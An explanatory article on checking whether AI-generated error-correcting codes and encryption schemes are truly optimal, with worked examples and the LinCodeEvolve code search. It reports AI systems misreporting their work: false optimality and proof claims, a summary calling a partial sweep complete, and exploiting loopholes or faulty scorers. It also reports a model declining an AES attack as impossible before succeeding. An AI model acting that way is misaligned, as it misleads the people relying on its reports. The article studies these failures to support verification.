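# Verifying the optimality of machine-generated cryptographic and communications designs

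## What a claim of optimality asserts

An error-correcting code is a set of words that differ from one another in enough places that a receiver can tell which one was sent even after noise has changed a few symbols. Disks, phones and space probes depend on these codes. Encryption and signature schemes protect against a hostile person rather than noise, by keeping a message secret or proving who sent it. Researchers have searched for good codes by computer since the 1960s, but they used to write the search programs, pick the constructions and prove the theorems themselves. AI models now do a good part of this work, and some of the results are described as "optimal". The word can mean several things, most of them weaker than a newcomer would expect.

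From here on, "the design" means the code, cryptographic scheme, circuit or communication protocol produced. "The designing system" means the program or AI model that produced it, by whatever method.

### A code and an encryption scheme

*Evolving Towards Better Codes* (Seddas, Shashkov and colleagues, 2026) describes LinCodeEvolve, a system in which a language model writes programs that construct binary codes and a separate evaluator computes how good each code is. One of the codes has the parameters [184, 21, 72]. Each codeword is 184 bits long and carries 21 bits of message, so there are 2^21 (about two million) codewords. The third parameter, 72, is the minimum distance, which means that any two codewords differ in at least 72 places and some pair differs in exactly 72. A receiver who picks the codeword nearest to what arrived will always correct up to 35 errors, because a word with that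 many errors is still closer to the original than to any other codeword. The code is linear, meaning that adding two codewords bit by bit (with 1 + 1 = 0) gives another codeword. CodeTables, the public list that Markus Grassl maintains, had listed 69 as the best known distance for that length and message size.

For cryptography, the example is *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026), which presents a way to encrypt one bit into n qubits so that an interceptor cannot split the ciphertext between two accomplices who could both read the bit once they learned the key. The key is a random string of n symbols from I, X, Y and Z, excluding the string of all I's. Each X, Y or Z specifies a measurement on one qubit, with outcome +1 or −1. The sender prepares the qubits so that the outcomes multiply to +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1, but are otherwise random. Anyone with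 the key can make the measurements and multiply the outcomes to recover the bit. The researchers credit GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, with finding both the construction and the proof in conversations with them. According to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, the scheme closely resembles one that Anne Broadbent and collaborators published earlier in the year, and the contribution is the security proof.

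Seddas and colleagues claim to have beaten 69, whereas Ananth and colleagues claim that nobody using n qubits can improve on their result by more than a constant factor.

### Achievability and converse

A design is optimal only with respect to an objective and a design class. The objective is the quantity being optimized, such as minimum distance, gate count or the number of bits sent. The design class is the set of alternatives the design is compared with. For the LinCodeEvolve code, the objective is minimum distance, and the class is all binary linear codes of length 184 with 21 message bits.

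A claim of optimality then has two parts. Achievability means that the design belongs to the class and reaches the stated value. The converse means that no member of the class does better. Proving a design optimal requires proving both parts for the same value.

A small case shows how unequal the halves are. Take the four words 000000, 111100, 110011 and 001111. They form six pairs, and a reader can check in a minute that each pair differs in exactly four places. That settles achievability: four words of length six can lie at distance 4 from one another. The converse is that five words cannot. Someone might try the other sixty words of length six one at a time and find that none of them can join the four. This is still not the converse, because five quite different words might do it. There are 7,624,512 ways to pick five words out of 64, and the converse covers every one of them. (Four is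 in fact the maximum; the proof comes with the other converses for codes.)

One example proves achievability, and anyone who has the example can check it. A converse also covers designs that nobody has built, so an example can't prove it. Checking every design is also infeasible at length 184. A linear code with 21 message bits is determined by 21 of its codewords, or 3,864 bits in total, which gives 2^3864 choices, so the proof needs an argument that doesn't go through them one by one.

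The literature mostly uses "lower bound" and "upper bound" for the two halves of an optimality claim, which is confusing because the terms switch depending on whether larger or smaller values are better. Where larger is better, as with minimum distance, a code supplies a lower bound on the best possible value and the converse is an upper bound. Where smaller is better, as with the attackers' chance of success, the converse is the lower bound. An upper bound may also apply to a single code rather than to the best possible value. Girard (2026), in *Random encoders and expurgation improve 1,873 entries of the Grassl qubit code*, reports 192 codes for protecting qubits, found by AI agents, and determines the exact distance of each with a lower and an upper bound. Each upper bound rules out a larger distance for that code, but not for other codes.

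For the encryption scheme, the converse came from other researchers. Ananth and colleagues prove that the two accomplices both recover the bit with probability at most 1/2 + ½·√(2^n/(4^n − 1)), which is about 50.05 percent for 20 qubits. Broadbent, Culf and Rochette (2025), in *Optimal Untelegraphable Encryption and Implications for Uncloneable Encryption*, had already proved that attackers can reach 1/2 plus a constant times 1/√d against any such scheme, where d is the dimension of the ciphertext, 2^n for n qubits. Both excesses over 1/2 shrink like 2^(−n/2), so the two bounds match up to a constant factor. The best previous converse had 1/d in place of 1/√d. Measured against that one, the same scheme with the same security proof would have been only the best so far, with a wide gap between the bounds, so whether a design counts as optimal depends partly on work unrelated to the design.

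### Weaker claims that go by the same name

"Optimal" most often means the best value known so far. Yeung (2026), in *Coding Agents for Coding Theory*, used a coding agent to look for large sets of six-letter words over a four-letter alphabet, with any two words at least three edits apart (an edit is an insertion, a deletion or a substitution). The published table gave 114 words as the best known and 176 as the upper bound. The project reached 120, so the true maximum may be anywhere from 120 to 176. An upper bound doesn't guarantee that a code of that size exists. *Bounds on codes*, part of the manual for the coding theory software package GUAVA, explains that no larger code exists, but there may be no known code that reaches the bound. Known records can also be beaten. Girard's codes raise 1,873 table entries, and Girard estimates that still better codes exist for 619 combinations of length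 and distance.

Narrowing the design class makes the converse easier to prove but weakens the claim of optimality. Three weeks before its first record, Yeung's project produced a summary stating that 112 words was "proven optimal" for codes that stay the same under all twelve even rearrangements of the four letters. A separately checked solver proof confirms that result. But the summary also presented the sweep as covering every kind of symmetry, and the later code of 120 words has less symmetry than the class required.

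The restriction to linear codes works the same way, and the four-word code shows how it can make a proof easier. That code is linear, and the size of a binary linear code is always a power of two. Proving it optimal among linear codes therefore requires ruling out only a linear code of eight words, whereas proving it optimal among all codes requires ruling out any code of five. Software can obscure this difference. *Bounds for parameters of codes*, part of the documentation for the free mathematics system SageMath, warns that several of its functions give bounds for linear codes only.

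Some optimality claims rest on an unproven assumption. Ragavan (2026) first published the encryption scheme separately, in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*. The one-time version in that paper needs no such assumption, but a version for repeated use and longer messages needs certain pseudorandom quantum states to exist. Any claim that the second version is optimal would depend on the same assumption. If the states did not exist, the security proof would fail and achievability would no longer be established.

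The unproved part can also be the converse itself. Varshamov–Tenengolts codes let a receiver recover a word that has lost one bit. *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes* (Weindel and Heckel, 2025) reports that these codes are asymptotically optimal, meaning that the ratio of their size to the maximum approaches 1 as the length grows. Researchers conjecture that they are the largest at every length, but have proved it only up to length 11. Weindel and Heckel's search, guided by a language model, found codes of the same size up to length 25, so its codes are optimal up to length 11 and match a conjectured optimum from 12 on. For two deletions, the same search set records for code size at lengths 12, 13 and 16. Asymptotic optimality does not guarantee that a code is the largest at a particular length, such as 20. Similarly, the encryption claim holds only up to a constant factor,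 so a scheme whose excess over 1/2 is some fixed fraction of the present one remains possible.

Optimality can also involve a trade-off between objectives. A code with words of length six can have two words at distance 6 (000000 and 111111), four words at distance 4, or all 64 words at distance 1. None of these beats another on both size and distance. Each is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative improves one objective without giving up some of another, so calling one of them "the optimal code" implicitly chooses an objective. Codes with the same size and distance can still differ on another objective. Seddas and colleagues compare two different [200, 21, 77] codes, one from LinCodeEvolve and one from prompting GPT-6 Astra directly. The first has 25 nonzero codewords of the smallest weight (the fewest ones) and the second has 75, so on a channel with little noise the first is less likely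 to let an error pass unnoticed.

In *Strongly-Optimal Structure Preserving Signatures from Type II Pairings*, Barthe, Fagerholm and colleagues used a synthesis tool to search signature schemes with the shortest possible keys and signatures for those that need the fewest pairings, a computationally intensive operation used in verification. They acknowledge that optimality in one measure is not enough where several measures of efficiency matter. They also acknowledge that schemes built on another kind of pairing, Type III, currently run faster, so minimizing the number of pairings is a different objective from minimizing running time.

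In its weakest sense, "optimal" means the best of what someone tried. Girard tested four other ways of building codes, none of which did better, and describes these results as findings about the versions and settings tried, "not general no-go statements". Seddas and colleagues report that at length 172, direct prompting of GPT-6 Astra reached distance 65 and LinCodeEvolve reached 66. Because more attempts might have closed the gap, as they note, a comparison like this measures search effort.

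### Security comes before efficiency

A claim that a code is optimal must also include a channel model, a statement of what the noise can do. The words 010101 and 101010 differ in all six places, so no two words of that length are safer against flipped bits. But if the channel can delete a bit, 010101 can lose its first bit and 101010 its last, and a receiver that gets 10101 can't tell which word was sent.

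In cryptography, the security model does this by stating the attacker's powers and what counts as a break. Broadbent and colleagues define the security model for unclonable encryption as a game. The attackers first agree on a strategy and on two messages. A referee encrypts one of the two at random and gives the ciphertext to the first attacker, who may apply any quantum operation to it and then sends one part of the result to each of two partners. The partners receive the key only after this step. Each guesses which message was encrypted, without communicating with the other, and the attackers win if both are right. Partners who always guess the first message win half the time under any scheme, so the objective is the excess of the winning probability over 1/2.

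The verdict on a scheme can change with the model. Ananth and colleagues recount that when attackers must recover a whole n-bit message instead of telling two messages apart, a scheme by Broadbent and Lord limits their probability of success to about 0.85^n, which approaches zero as n grows. But a natural attempt to hide a single bit in the same kind of qubits fails against an attack that succeeds about 85 percent of the time, however many qubits the sender uses. A claim that a scheme is "the most secure" therefore can't be checked until the model is specified.

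This is also why a design must be secure to belong to the design class, and why efficiency is compared only among the class's members. Otherwise, sending the message in the clear would beat any encryption scheme, since it is faster and adds no length. In the signature schemes of Barthe and colleagues, verification needs at least three pairings when attackers may choose which messages are signed, but two are enough when attackers see only signatures on random messages. (The security proofs assume that attackers use only generic operations on the underlying groups, an idealisation discussed later with the cryptographic converses.) The two-pairing scheme is optimal against the weaker attacker but, by the three-pairing bound, insecure against the stronger one, so anyone facing the stronger attacker would be wrong to call it "more efficient" than its three-pairing rival.

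The condition can also fail long after people have compared the designs. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers at the company used Claude Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack affects no production system at present. But any ranking that compared HAWK's speed or signature size with those of rivals at equal strength must now use a lower estimate of HAWK's strength.

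### Rewriting the claim

"The system found an optimal protocol" gives a checker nothing to work on. It has to become a sentence that names the objective, the design class, the security or channel model, the assumptions and the value to beat. Suppose the protocol lets two offices find out whether they hold the same file. A checkable version would be:

> Two parties each hold a 1,000-bit file and share an error-free link. Using the protocol, both learn with certainty whether the files are identical after exchanging at most 1,001 bits. No deterministic protocol that is always right uses fewer bits in the worst case. The claim depends on no unproved assumption.

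Achievability holds because one side can send the whole file and the other can answer with one bit. For the converse, suppose that for two different files, x and y, the exchange of bits were the same when both sides hold x as when both hold y. It would also be the same when one side holds x and the other holds y, so the protocol would wrongly report a match. Each of the 2^1000 possible files therefore needs its own exchange, and reporting a mismatch needs at least one more. That total exceeds the 2^1000 exchanges that 1,000 bits allow.

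The 1,001-bit minimum applies only to protocols that are deterministic and always right. If the parties share random bits and accept one error in a million file comparisons, they can pick 20 random subsets of the 1,000 positions and compare only whether each subset holds an odd or an even number of ones. If the files differ, each parity comparison has a 50% chance of revealing it, so all 20 miss with probability 2^−20, slightly under one in a million. This protocol sends 21 bits. The proof of the 1,001-bit minimum is still correct, because it covers a smaller class of designs.

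The encryption claim can be spelled out in the same way. Among schemes that encrypt one bit into n qubits and always decrypt correctly, this one limits the two partners' joint success probability in a single use to 1/2 plus a term of order 2^(−n/2). This bound holds against attackers with unlimited computing power and relies on no unproved assumption. No scheme in the class can improve that term by more than a constant factor. The LinCodeEvolve claim is that, among binary linear codes of length 184 with 21 message bits, this one has minimum distance 72, where CodeTables listed 69 on 25 September 2026. This claim needs a date because it states a record, and it contains no converse.

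## Why the designing system's own word is not evidence

A designing system's statement that its design is optimal supports that claim only to the extent that the system is more likely to make the statement when the claim is true than when it is false. This applies whether the system is asked about the fully written claim, which would be the easiest test, or has already called the design "optimal" in its output, as often happens.

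Suppose a system produces 1,000 designs, of which 50 are optimal, and it labels 90 percent of the optimal designs and 60 percent of the others "optimal". The label then appears on 45 optimal designs and 570 others, so a labelled design has about a 7 percent chance of being optimal, compared with 5 percent for any design picked at random. If the system mislabelled only 1 percent of the non-optimal designs, nine or ten of them would carry the label, and about 83 percent of labelled designs would be optimal.

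Both calculations assume that the system recognizes 90 percent of its own successes, yet its label may still give users almost no information. The label multiplies the odds that the claim is true by the ratio of the two rates, which is 1.5 in the first case and 90 in the second. Even in the first case the label is evidence, but it raises the probability by only two percentage points. A checker who doesn't know the false rate can't tell which case applies, and hardly anyone knows that rate for claims of optimality.

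### Why the false rate is unknown

Measuring how often a system's claims are false would take a large set of designs whose optimality someone has already settled by other means. Achievability claims are easy enough to check, since anyone can compute a code's minimum distance and compare it with what the system claimed. Seddas and colleagues built LinCodeEvolve so that a program's claims about its code never change the code's score. For converse claims, the correct answers are mostly unknown. The largest code of the kind Yeung studied has between 120 and 176 words, so nobody could say whether a model was right to call 120 the maximum. A low rate of false claims on small cases with known answers, such as the deletion-correcting codes up to length 11, would be weak support for a claim at length 25, because a language model may have seen those answers in training and a computer can often settle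 small cases by brute force.

Incentives raise the rate of false claims. Developers train designing systems, or choose among them, on reported success, and if a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one, a system does best by always claiming success. First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on research problems they have solved but not published, tried a different rule in October 2026. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that a wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank or an admitted partial result scored zero. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, claiming success raises the expected score only when the claim is more likely right than wrong. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), one of the five systems, built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five of the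 ten problems and got three of the other five right. People who receive a design seldom know whether the system that produced it ever faced such a penalty.

Users can also unintentionally raise the rate of false optimality claims. Suppose a system wrongly claims optimality in 1 percent of runs, and a user runs it 100 times on a problem where it never finds an optimal design, keeping any run that ends in the claim. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 percent. A reader who sees only the surviving run faces roughly the 60 percent risk from the first calculation.

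Better scoring wouldn't establish the converse, because the converse is about designs the system never examined. Even a long search at length 184 tries only a tiny share of the possible codes, the ones that look promising. If a better code lies elsewhere, the search and the system's report will be the same as if no better code existed. Unless the system also has an argument that covers the designs it skipped, it is almost as likely to report that nothing better exists when that is false as when it is true. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model rewrites programs and a scorer rates what they produce, but does not rely on it to prove theorems. Mathematicians have to supply the argument that leads from AlphaEvolve's constructions to a general statement.

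Language models can claim that a design is optimal when it is not. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes an attempt by a proof-writing system running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The system wrongly claimed that the exact optimum in its problem was 3/5 and that the known impossibility bound of 2/3 was therefore loose.

### The AES episode

AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is the most widely used cipher for encrypting data under a shared key. With a 128-bit key it scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and cryptographers gauge its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. In work published in July 2026, an Anthropic researcher asked Claude Mythos Preview to improve on the best of these attacks. At first the model would not engage, claiming that improvement was impossible. The messages Anthropic quotes are a little softer. In one, the model called five and six rounds "just genuinely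 hard", and in another it wrote that the search had found nothing on five to seven rounds "because there's nothing easy to find".

The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem impossible and so don't try, and later asked for an attack on seven rounds. In three more short prompts over the next days, the researcher refused easier targets and gave no technical hints. Three days after the last prompt, the model had the central idea. Nasr and Carlini estimate in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that the attack, after further refinement, takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 encryptions. The previous best attack with the same amount of data, from 2013, needed 2^99, so the new one is 200 to 800 times faster. It still requires the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, so AES is unaffected in practice.

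The early verdict was an informal converse, a claim that no better attack was within reach. The researcher's instructions changed between that verdict and the discovery, but the cipher did not. A verdict that changes with encouragement depends on the prompt at least as much as on the cipher. The softer wording is defensible, since an attack that cost about $100,000 in computing was hardly "easy to find", but anyone who had asked whether a better attack existed would have got the wrong answer. Similarly, in the company's work on the HAWK signature scheme, two agents running the same model investigated the idea behind the eventual attack, and one rejected it as infeasible while the other made it work.

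The model's later claim that it had a faster attack also needed checking. Nasr and Carlini estimate that the core idea took tens of hours to produce and that they spent hundreds of hours validating it. Nobody can run the full attack, so they tested it on a miniature version of the cipher, where it recovered all eight keys, and on real seven-round AES, using knowledge of the key in place of the two infeasible steps, where it recovered 50 keys out of 50. When they timed the main components, the speedup was smaller than the operation count had suggested. It was about 360-fold over the 2013 attack as published, and about 115-fold when that attack got the same programming improvements.

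These tests persuaded the two researchers, but outsiders are more reserved. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) says it is unclear how real the speed-up is, because the analysis exists only on paper. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a walkthrough of the result, notes that the result appeared in a technical report without peer review. The published transcript of the discovery doesn't settle the matter either, because Mythos Preview itself rewrote it for clarity before Anthropic (2026) released it.

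### How often models claim too much

One episode can't show how often systems make false claims. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure such a rate, although for claims to have proved something, not claims of optimality. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used a language model to turn advanced competition problems into false statements, had experts refine them, and asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, went along with the false statement 29 percent of the time. Replacing 60 with 29 in the first calculation would give a labelled design about a 14 percent chance of being optimal. The comparison is loose because the user in this experiment asks for the false proof, so the rate reflects sycophancy as well as plain error.

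*QEDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of university-level proofs, includes a theorem about minimum spanning trees (the cheapest networks that connect a set of points) that is false in one direction. Several models invented properties of graphs to prove it. GPT-5 Pro noticed that the statement was false and then "proved" a different false one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) gives one point to an answer that adds an assumption or proves a similar statement without admitting the change, and two points to an answer that openly recognizes the falsehood. Claims of optimality can fail in the same way, as when a summary in Yeung's project described a partial sweep as complete.

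Experts often find errors in machine-written solutions to research problems. The mathematicians who wrote the questions for *IMProofBench* (2025) found logical errors in 40 percent of the responses from Claude Opus 4.6. In June 2026, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten unpublished problems to four systems and recruited 30 experts to referee the 39 solutions they received (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes one of the four systems, reports that referees accepted six of that system's solutions with at most minor revisions and rejected two. A single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four of the nine problems in the same comparison. The rules asked for ten solutions even if a system had fewer to offer, so not every failed solution is a false claim of success, and the failure rates are upper limits on the rate of false claims.

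The referees' reports suggest that a reader could not tell the good solutions from the bad by how they looked. Abouzaid and colleagues note that the AI solutions tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest ones, sometimes citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. The mathematician Terence Tao says in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer too, emphasizing the wrong things, but "AI has broken that signal."

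Developers can also misjudge their own systems' work. In *First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI reports that it initially believed its model's answer to one of the first ten First Proof problems was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

### Faulty scorers

Many designing systems make no claims in words. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes applying AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. In that kind of search, success means a high score from an automated evaluator. Such a score is much better evidence than a chatbot's statement, but it is only as reliable as the evaluator.

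Suppose a scorer is meant to compute the minimum distance of a list of words but, to save time, compares each word only with the next one. In the list 000000, 111111, 000001, 111110, neighbouring words differ in six, five and six places, so the scorer reports a distance of 5. This is higher than the true maximum for four words of length six, which is 4. The list's actual minimum distance is 1, because the first and third words differ in a single place.

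This can happen without any intention to deceive. The search keeps whatever scores highest, and where real improvements are rare or nonexistent, the highest scores go to designs that the scorer overrates. If the scorer badly overrates one candidate in a million, a search through a hundred million will find about a hundred of them, and any one of them can outrank every correctly scored design. A longer search therefore makes a faulty scorer more dangerous. Tao, who co-wrote the AlphaEvolve study, told Live Science that AI systems given a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal".

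A carelessly worded problem has the same effect as a faulty scorer. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra attempt open conjectures in geometry. Two of its eleven apparent solutions exploited omissions in the researchers' wording of the problem. In one, setting a parameter to zero meant that the central equation imposed no condition. The researchers excluded both problems from the count because the answers were correct for the problems as written but did not help with the conjectures. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* makes the mathematician responsible for designing scorers that reflect the intended mathematics.

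### Asking again

If one answer multiplies the odds by 1.5, ten answers with independent errors would multiply them by 1.5^10, or about 58, and lift a 5 percent chance to 75 percent. But a model that wrongly calls a design optimal because it misinterprets the problem, or has no information about a better construction, will probably repeat the error in a fresh conversation. In the extreme case, where it errs on the same 60 percent of designs every time, ten matching answers raise the chance only to 7 percent, the same as one answer.

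Asking the model how sure it is doesn't help much either. Khaitan and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of resolving, and to give a probability for each. After an audit, 87 remained. The mean stated probability was 62 percent, but the model resolved only nine, or 10 percent, and the one problem to which it gave 90 percent remained unsolved. A forecaster who answered "50 percent" every time would have scored better for accuracy. The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so they don't measure how often it wrongly announces a finished proof, but they do show that its stated probabilities can't be read as frequencies.

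A second copy of the model has the same training as the first, so it makes many of the same mistakes. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own method, in which a model from the same family both extracts the premises of a proof and judges them. Models from different developers are a better choice, but their mistakes overlap too. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), eleven models reviewed 200 papers with 717 known flaws. Of these flaws, 131 were overclaims, where the prose claims more than the mathematics supports, as an unjustified "optimal" would. The average model found 35 percent of the overclaims. If each model had missed them independently, with the same chance for every overclaim, all eleven would have missed about one of the 131 (131 × 0.65^11). They all missed 21. Some overclaims may be hard for any reader to spot, but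 even then a vote among models would mislead a checker who relied on it.

Recorded votes also need checking, because some may not come from real reviews. In the run that *Viva La Vida* describes, three models from different developers served as verifiers of the false 3/5 claim, and the stored record shows three rejections. Two were real reviews. One of these came from a Gemini model and identified fatal flaws in the argument. The prover also used a Gemini model, so a verifier from the same family can still catch an error. The third was a failed connection to the model, which the software had saved as a rejection.

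### An assertion and a certificate

The designing system can supply a proof that others can check. Suppose it claims that no bits x, y and z satisfy x + y = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1, where 1 + 1 = 0 as before. Without a proof, a checker must either trust the system or try all eight combinations. If the system also states that the three equations should be added together, the checker can do the sum. Each bit appears twice on the left and cancels, leaving 0, while the right side is 1 + 1 + 1 = 1. Any solution would therefore make 0 equal to 1, so there is none. With a thousand unknowns there would be 2^1000 combinations to try, but a checker given a list of which equations to add could still verify the claim quickly.

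That list is a certificate, which is data that lets anyone confirm a claim by a simple check without trusting whoever supplied it. Computer scientists call a program that supplies one with every answer a certifying algorithm. By the likelihood argument, a certificate is much stronger evidence than the word "optimal", which any system can output about a bad design, because no system can find equations that sum to 0 = 1 when a solution exists. Barring errors in the addition, a false claim never passes the check, even if the list came from a random guess or from someone trying to deceive. A certificate can also cover designs that the system never examined, which the bare assertion did not.

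GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra supplied the security proof for the unclonable encryption scheme of Ananth and colleagues. The proof counts as evidence because a reader can follow each step, whatever the model's record. In cryptanalysis, a working attack serves as a certificate. Cryptography Engineering contrasts the AES result with the HAWK attack, which runs in a few hours against a weakened challenge version provided by HAWK's designers. Anyone can run the attack code and see whether it recovers the key.

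A certificate supports only the statement it certifies. Khaitan and colleagues had every solution written out for the proof assistant Lean, including the two that exploited gaps in the wording. Lean accepted both because each proves the statement as written. Many claims also have no simple check. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) treats acceptance by a reliable verifier as a strong warrant for a result, but adds that this is possible only in fields that have such verifiers.

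### Systems with a good record

People believe a colleague who is usually right, and there is some reason to give a machine similar credit. The probabilities that Khaitan and colleagues collected were far too high, but they did put the problems in a useful order. The model resolved four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least 75 percent (24 percent), compared with five of the other 70 (7 percent), so someone with time for only a few attempts should start with the 17. Similarly, a laboratory with fifty machine-made designs and one expert can reasonably use the system's confidence to decide which design the expert sees first.

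A system's track record can't replace checking its claim, because the record comes from a particular mix of true and false claims and doesn't carry over to a different mix. Suppose a system was tested on statements of which half were true, and 90 percent of the ones it endorsed were true. Its endorsement then multiplies the odds that a statement is true by nine. If only 5 percent of new designs are optimal, the same factor gives a design it calls optimal about a 32 percent chance of being so. Every problem in First Proof had a complete human solution before any system saw it, so a proof existed, whereas a claim that nothing beats a new design may be false and therefore have no proof.

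A record also exists only because people kept checking. If a laboratory stops checking once the record looks good, it cannot tell when a new version of the model, or a harder kind of problem, makes the old figure wrong. A mistaken "optimal" is also unusually hard to discover by accident, because people who believe it stop looking for something better. If the researcher at Anthropic had accepted the model's first verdict on AES, the faster attack would not have been found and the verdict would still look sound.

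## Checking that the design does what is claimed

A reader can verify that a binary linear code achieves its claimed parameters without trusting the system that designed it, by computing the minimum distance from the generator matrix. This matrix is a table of bits with k rows and n columns, and adding its rows together in every combination produces all the codewords. The checker first confirms that the matrix has the stated size and that its rows are independent, meaning that no combination of them adds up to zero. If the rows were dependent, the code would carry fewer than k message bits. Both checks are quick, and nearly all the work is in computing the minimum distance.

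### Finding the lightest codeword

If you add two codewords bit by bit, the sum has a 1 exactly where they differ. In a linear code the sum is itself a codeword, so the minimum distance equals the smallest weight (number of ones) of any nonzero codeword. For the four-word code 000000, 111100, 110011, 001111, you count the ones in three words instead of comparing six pairs. For a code with 21 message bits, you check 2,097,151 codewords instead of 2.2 trillion pairs.

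A computer can check two million codewords quickly, but every extra message bit doubles the work. If 21 message bits take one second, 40 take six days and 60 take about 17,000 years. Computing the minimum distance is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that avoids this kind of growth for all codes.

The Brouwer–Zimmermann algorithm, which both SageMath and the algebra system Magma provide, can often stop after listing a small part of the codewords. It uses information sets, which are sets of k positions whose bits determine the whole codeword. In the four-word code, positions 1 and 3 form an information set because each codeword has a different pair of bits there (00, 11, 10 or 01). So do positions 2 and 5, and positions 4 and 6. A nonzero codeword has at least one 1 in every information set. The codewords with exactly one 1 in positions 1 and 3 are 110011 and 001111, both of weight 4. Any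 other nonzero codeword has two 1s in those positions and at least one in each of the other two sets, so its weight is also at least 4. The algorithm can therefore return a distance of 4 without listing 111100.

For larger codes, the algorithm works in rounds, listing the codewords with one 1 in an information set, then two, then three. The lowest weight found so far is an upper bound on the code's distance, the minimum possible weight of an unlisted word is a lower bound, and the algorithm stops when the two meet. Suppose a code of length 50 with 25 message bits has distance 10, and its positions split into two information sets. Once the algorithm has listed the words with up to four ones in either set, every other nonzero word has at least five ones in each and so weighs at least 10. This requires listing 30,550 of the code's 33.5 million words.

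For a [184, 21, 72] code, the same method saves no work. At most eight disjoint information sets fit into 184 positions, and proving a distance of 72 with all eight would mean listing the codewords with up to eight ones in each set. That is 3.2 million codewords, counting repeats, while the whole code has only 2.1 million. Plain enumeration is the better check, and it also gives the number of codewords of every weight.

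When an exact check would take too long, researchers use a random search for low-weight codewords. A typical program picks a random information set, lists the codewords with only one or two 1s in those positions, keeps the one with the lowest weight and repeats with another set. If it finds a word of weight 70 in a code with a claimed distance of 72, the claim is false, and anyone can confirm this from the word. Failing to find a word of weight below 72 doesn't prove the claim, as Seddas and colleagues point out.

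A search can miss a code's lightest codewords. In the [200, 21, 77] code, only 25 of the 2,097,151 nonzero codewords have weight 77. A program that drew 100,000 codewords at random would have a 30 percent chance of missing all 25 and so reporting too large a minimum distance. Practical searches favour light words and do much better, but calculating their chance of a miss requires knowing how many light words the code contains, which is what the search was supposed to find out.

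### LinCodeEvolve

LinCodeEvolve, which Seddas and colleagues built at the Swiss university EPFL, can run an exact check on every code that a generated program returns, because at the dimensions they study the check takes seconds, while the language model takes minutes to make a proposal. Each run uses a fixed length and number of message bits for which CodeTables shows a gap between the best known distance and the upper bound.

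A run keeps an archive of up to 96 programs, each with the code it constructs. In every round, the framework picks a parent program and sends the model that program's code, its exact distance, the number of codewords of minimum weight and the results of earlier attempts. In the main mode, the framework then calls the model three times, first to diagnose the current code, then to make a plan based on a particular construction, and finally to write a program that carries out the plan. The program can call any of 87 construction and search routines that the researchers wrote by hand, mostly from the coding literature. In another mode, the model has no direct access to these routines.

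The framework runs the new program once, under a time limit, and the program may try many matrices but returns only one. If that matrix is binary, has the right size and has independent rows, the evaluator computes the code's full weight distribution. A program that crashes or runs out of time gets its parent's score and stays out of the archive. The model often returned the parent's matrix unchanged, so the framework also rejects any code it already holds. Eight populations of programs evolve in parallel, most of them devoted to one family of constructions, and programs migrate between them every six generations.

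The score ranks codes by distance and breaks ties in favor of the code with fewer codewords of minimum weight. Distance alone would be a poor guide because it is a whole number and many changes to a code don't affect it. A code of distance 71 reaches 72 only when it has no codewords of weight 71 left, so a drop in their number shows progress before the distance changes.

The researchers chose where to search after noticing that, for 21 message bits, CodeTables listed a distance of 64 at every length from 165 to 173, which can happen when someone pads an old code with zeros. They suggested starting from quasi-cyclic codes of length 170, whose codewords consist of two blocks of 85 bits. Rotating both blocks by one place gives another codeword. Modulo 2, x^85 − 1 has factors of degree 1, 4 and 8, and since 1 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 21, this length suits codes with 21 message bits.

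Seven codes beat the listed distances:

| Code | Distance listed before | How the code is built |
|---|---|---|
| [172, 21, 66] | 64 | two blocks of 85 bits and 2 more bits |
| [173, 20, 68] | 67 | two blocks of 85 bits and 3 more bits |
| [176, 21, 68] | 66 | two blocks of 85 bits and 6 more bits |
| [181, 21, 70] | 68 | two blocks of 85 bits and 11 more bits |
| [184, 21, 72] | 69 | two blocks of 85 bits and 14 more bits |
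| [189, 22, 72] | 71 | three blocks of 63 bits |
| [200, 21, 77] | 76 | a known code of length 240 with 40 positions deleted |

With standard modifications, the seven codes improve 22 table entries. Deleting one position lowers the distance by at most one, so the [184, 21, 72] code gives a code of length 183 with distance at least 71, where CodeTables had 68. Appending bits to every codeword can't lower the distance, so the same code also gives distance at least 72 at lengths 185, 186 and 187, where the table had 70, 70 and 71. Adding a parity bit to the [200, 21, 77] code makes every weight even, which raises the distance to 78 at length 201, where the table had 77. The researchers claim only that all 22 are records.

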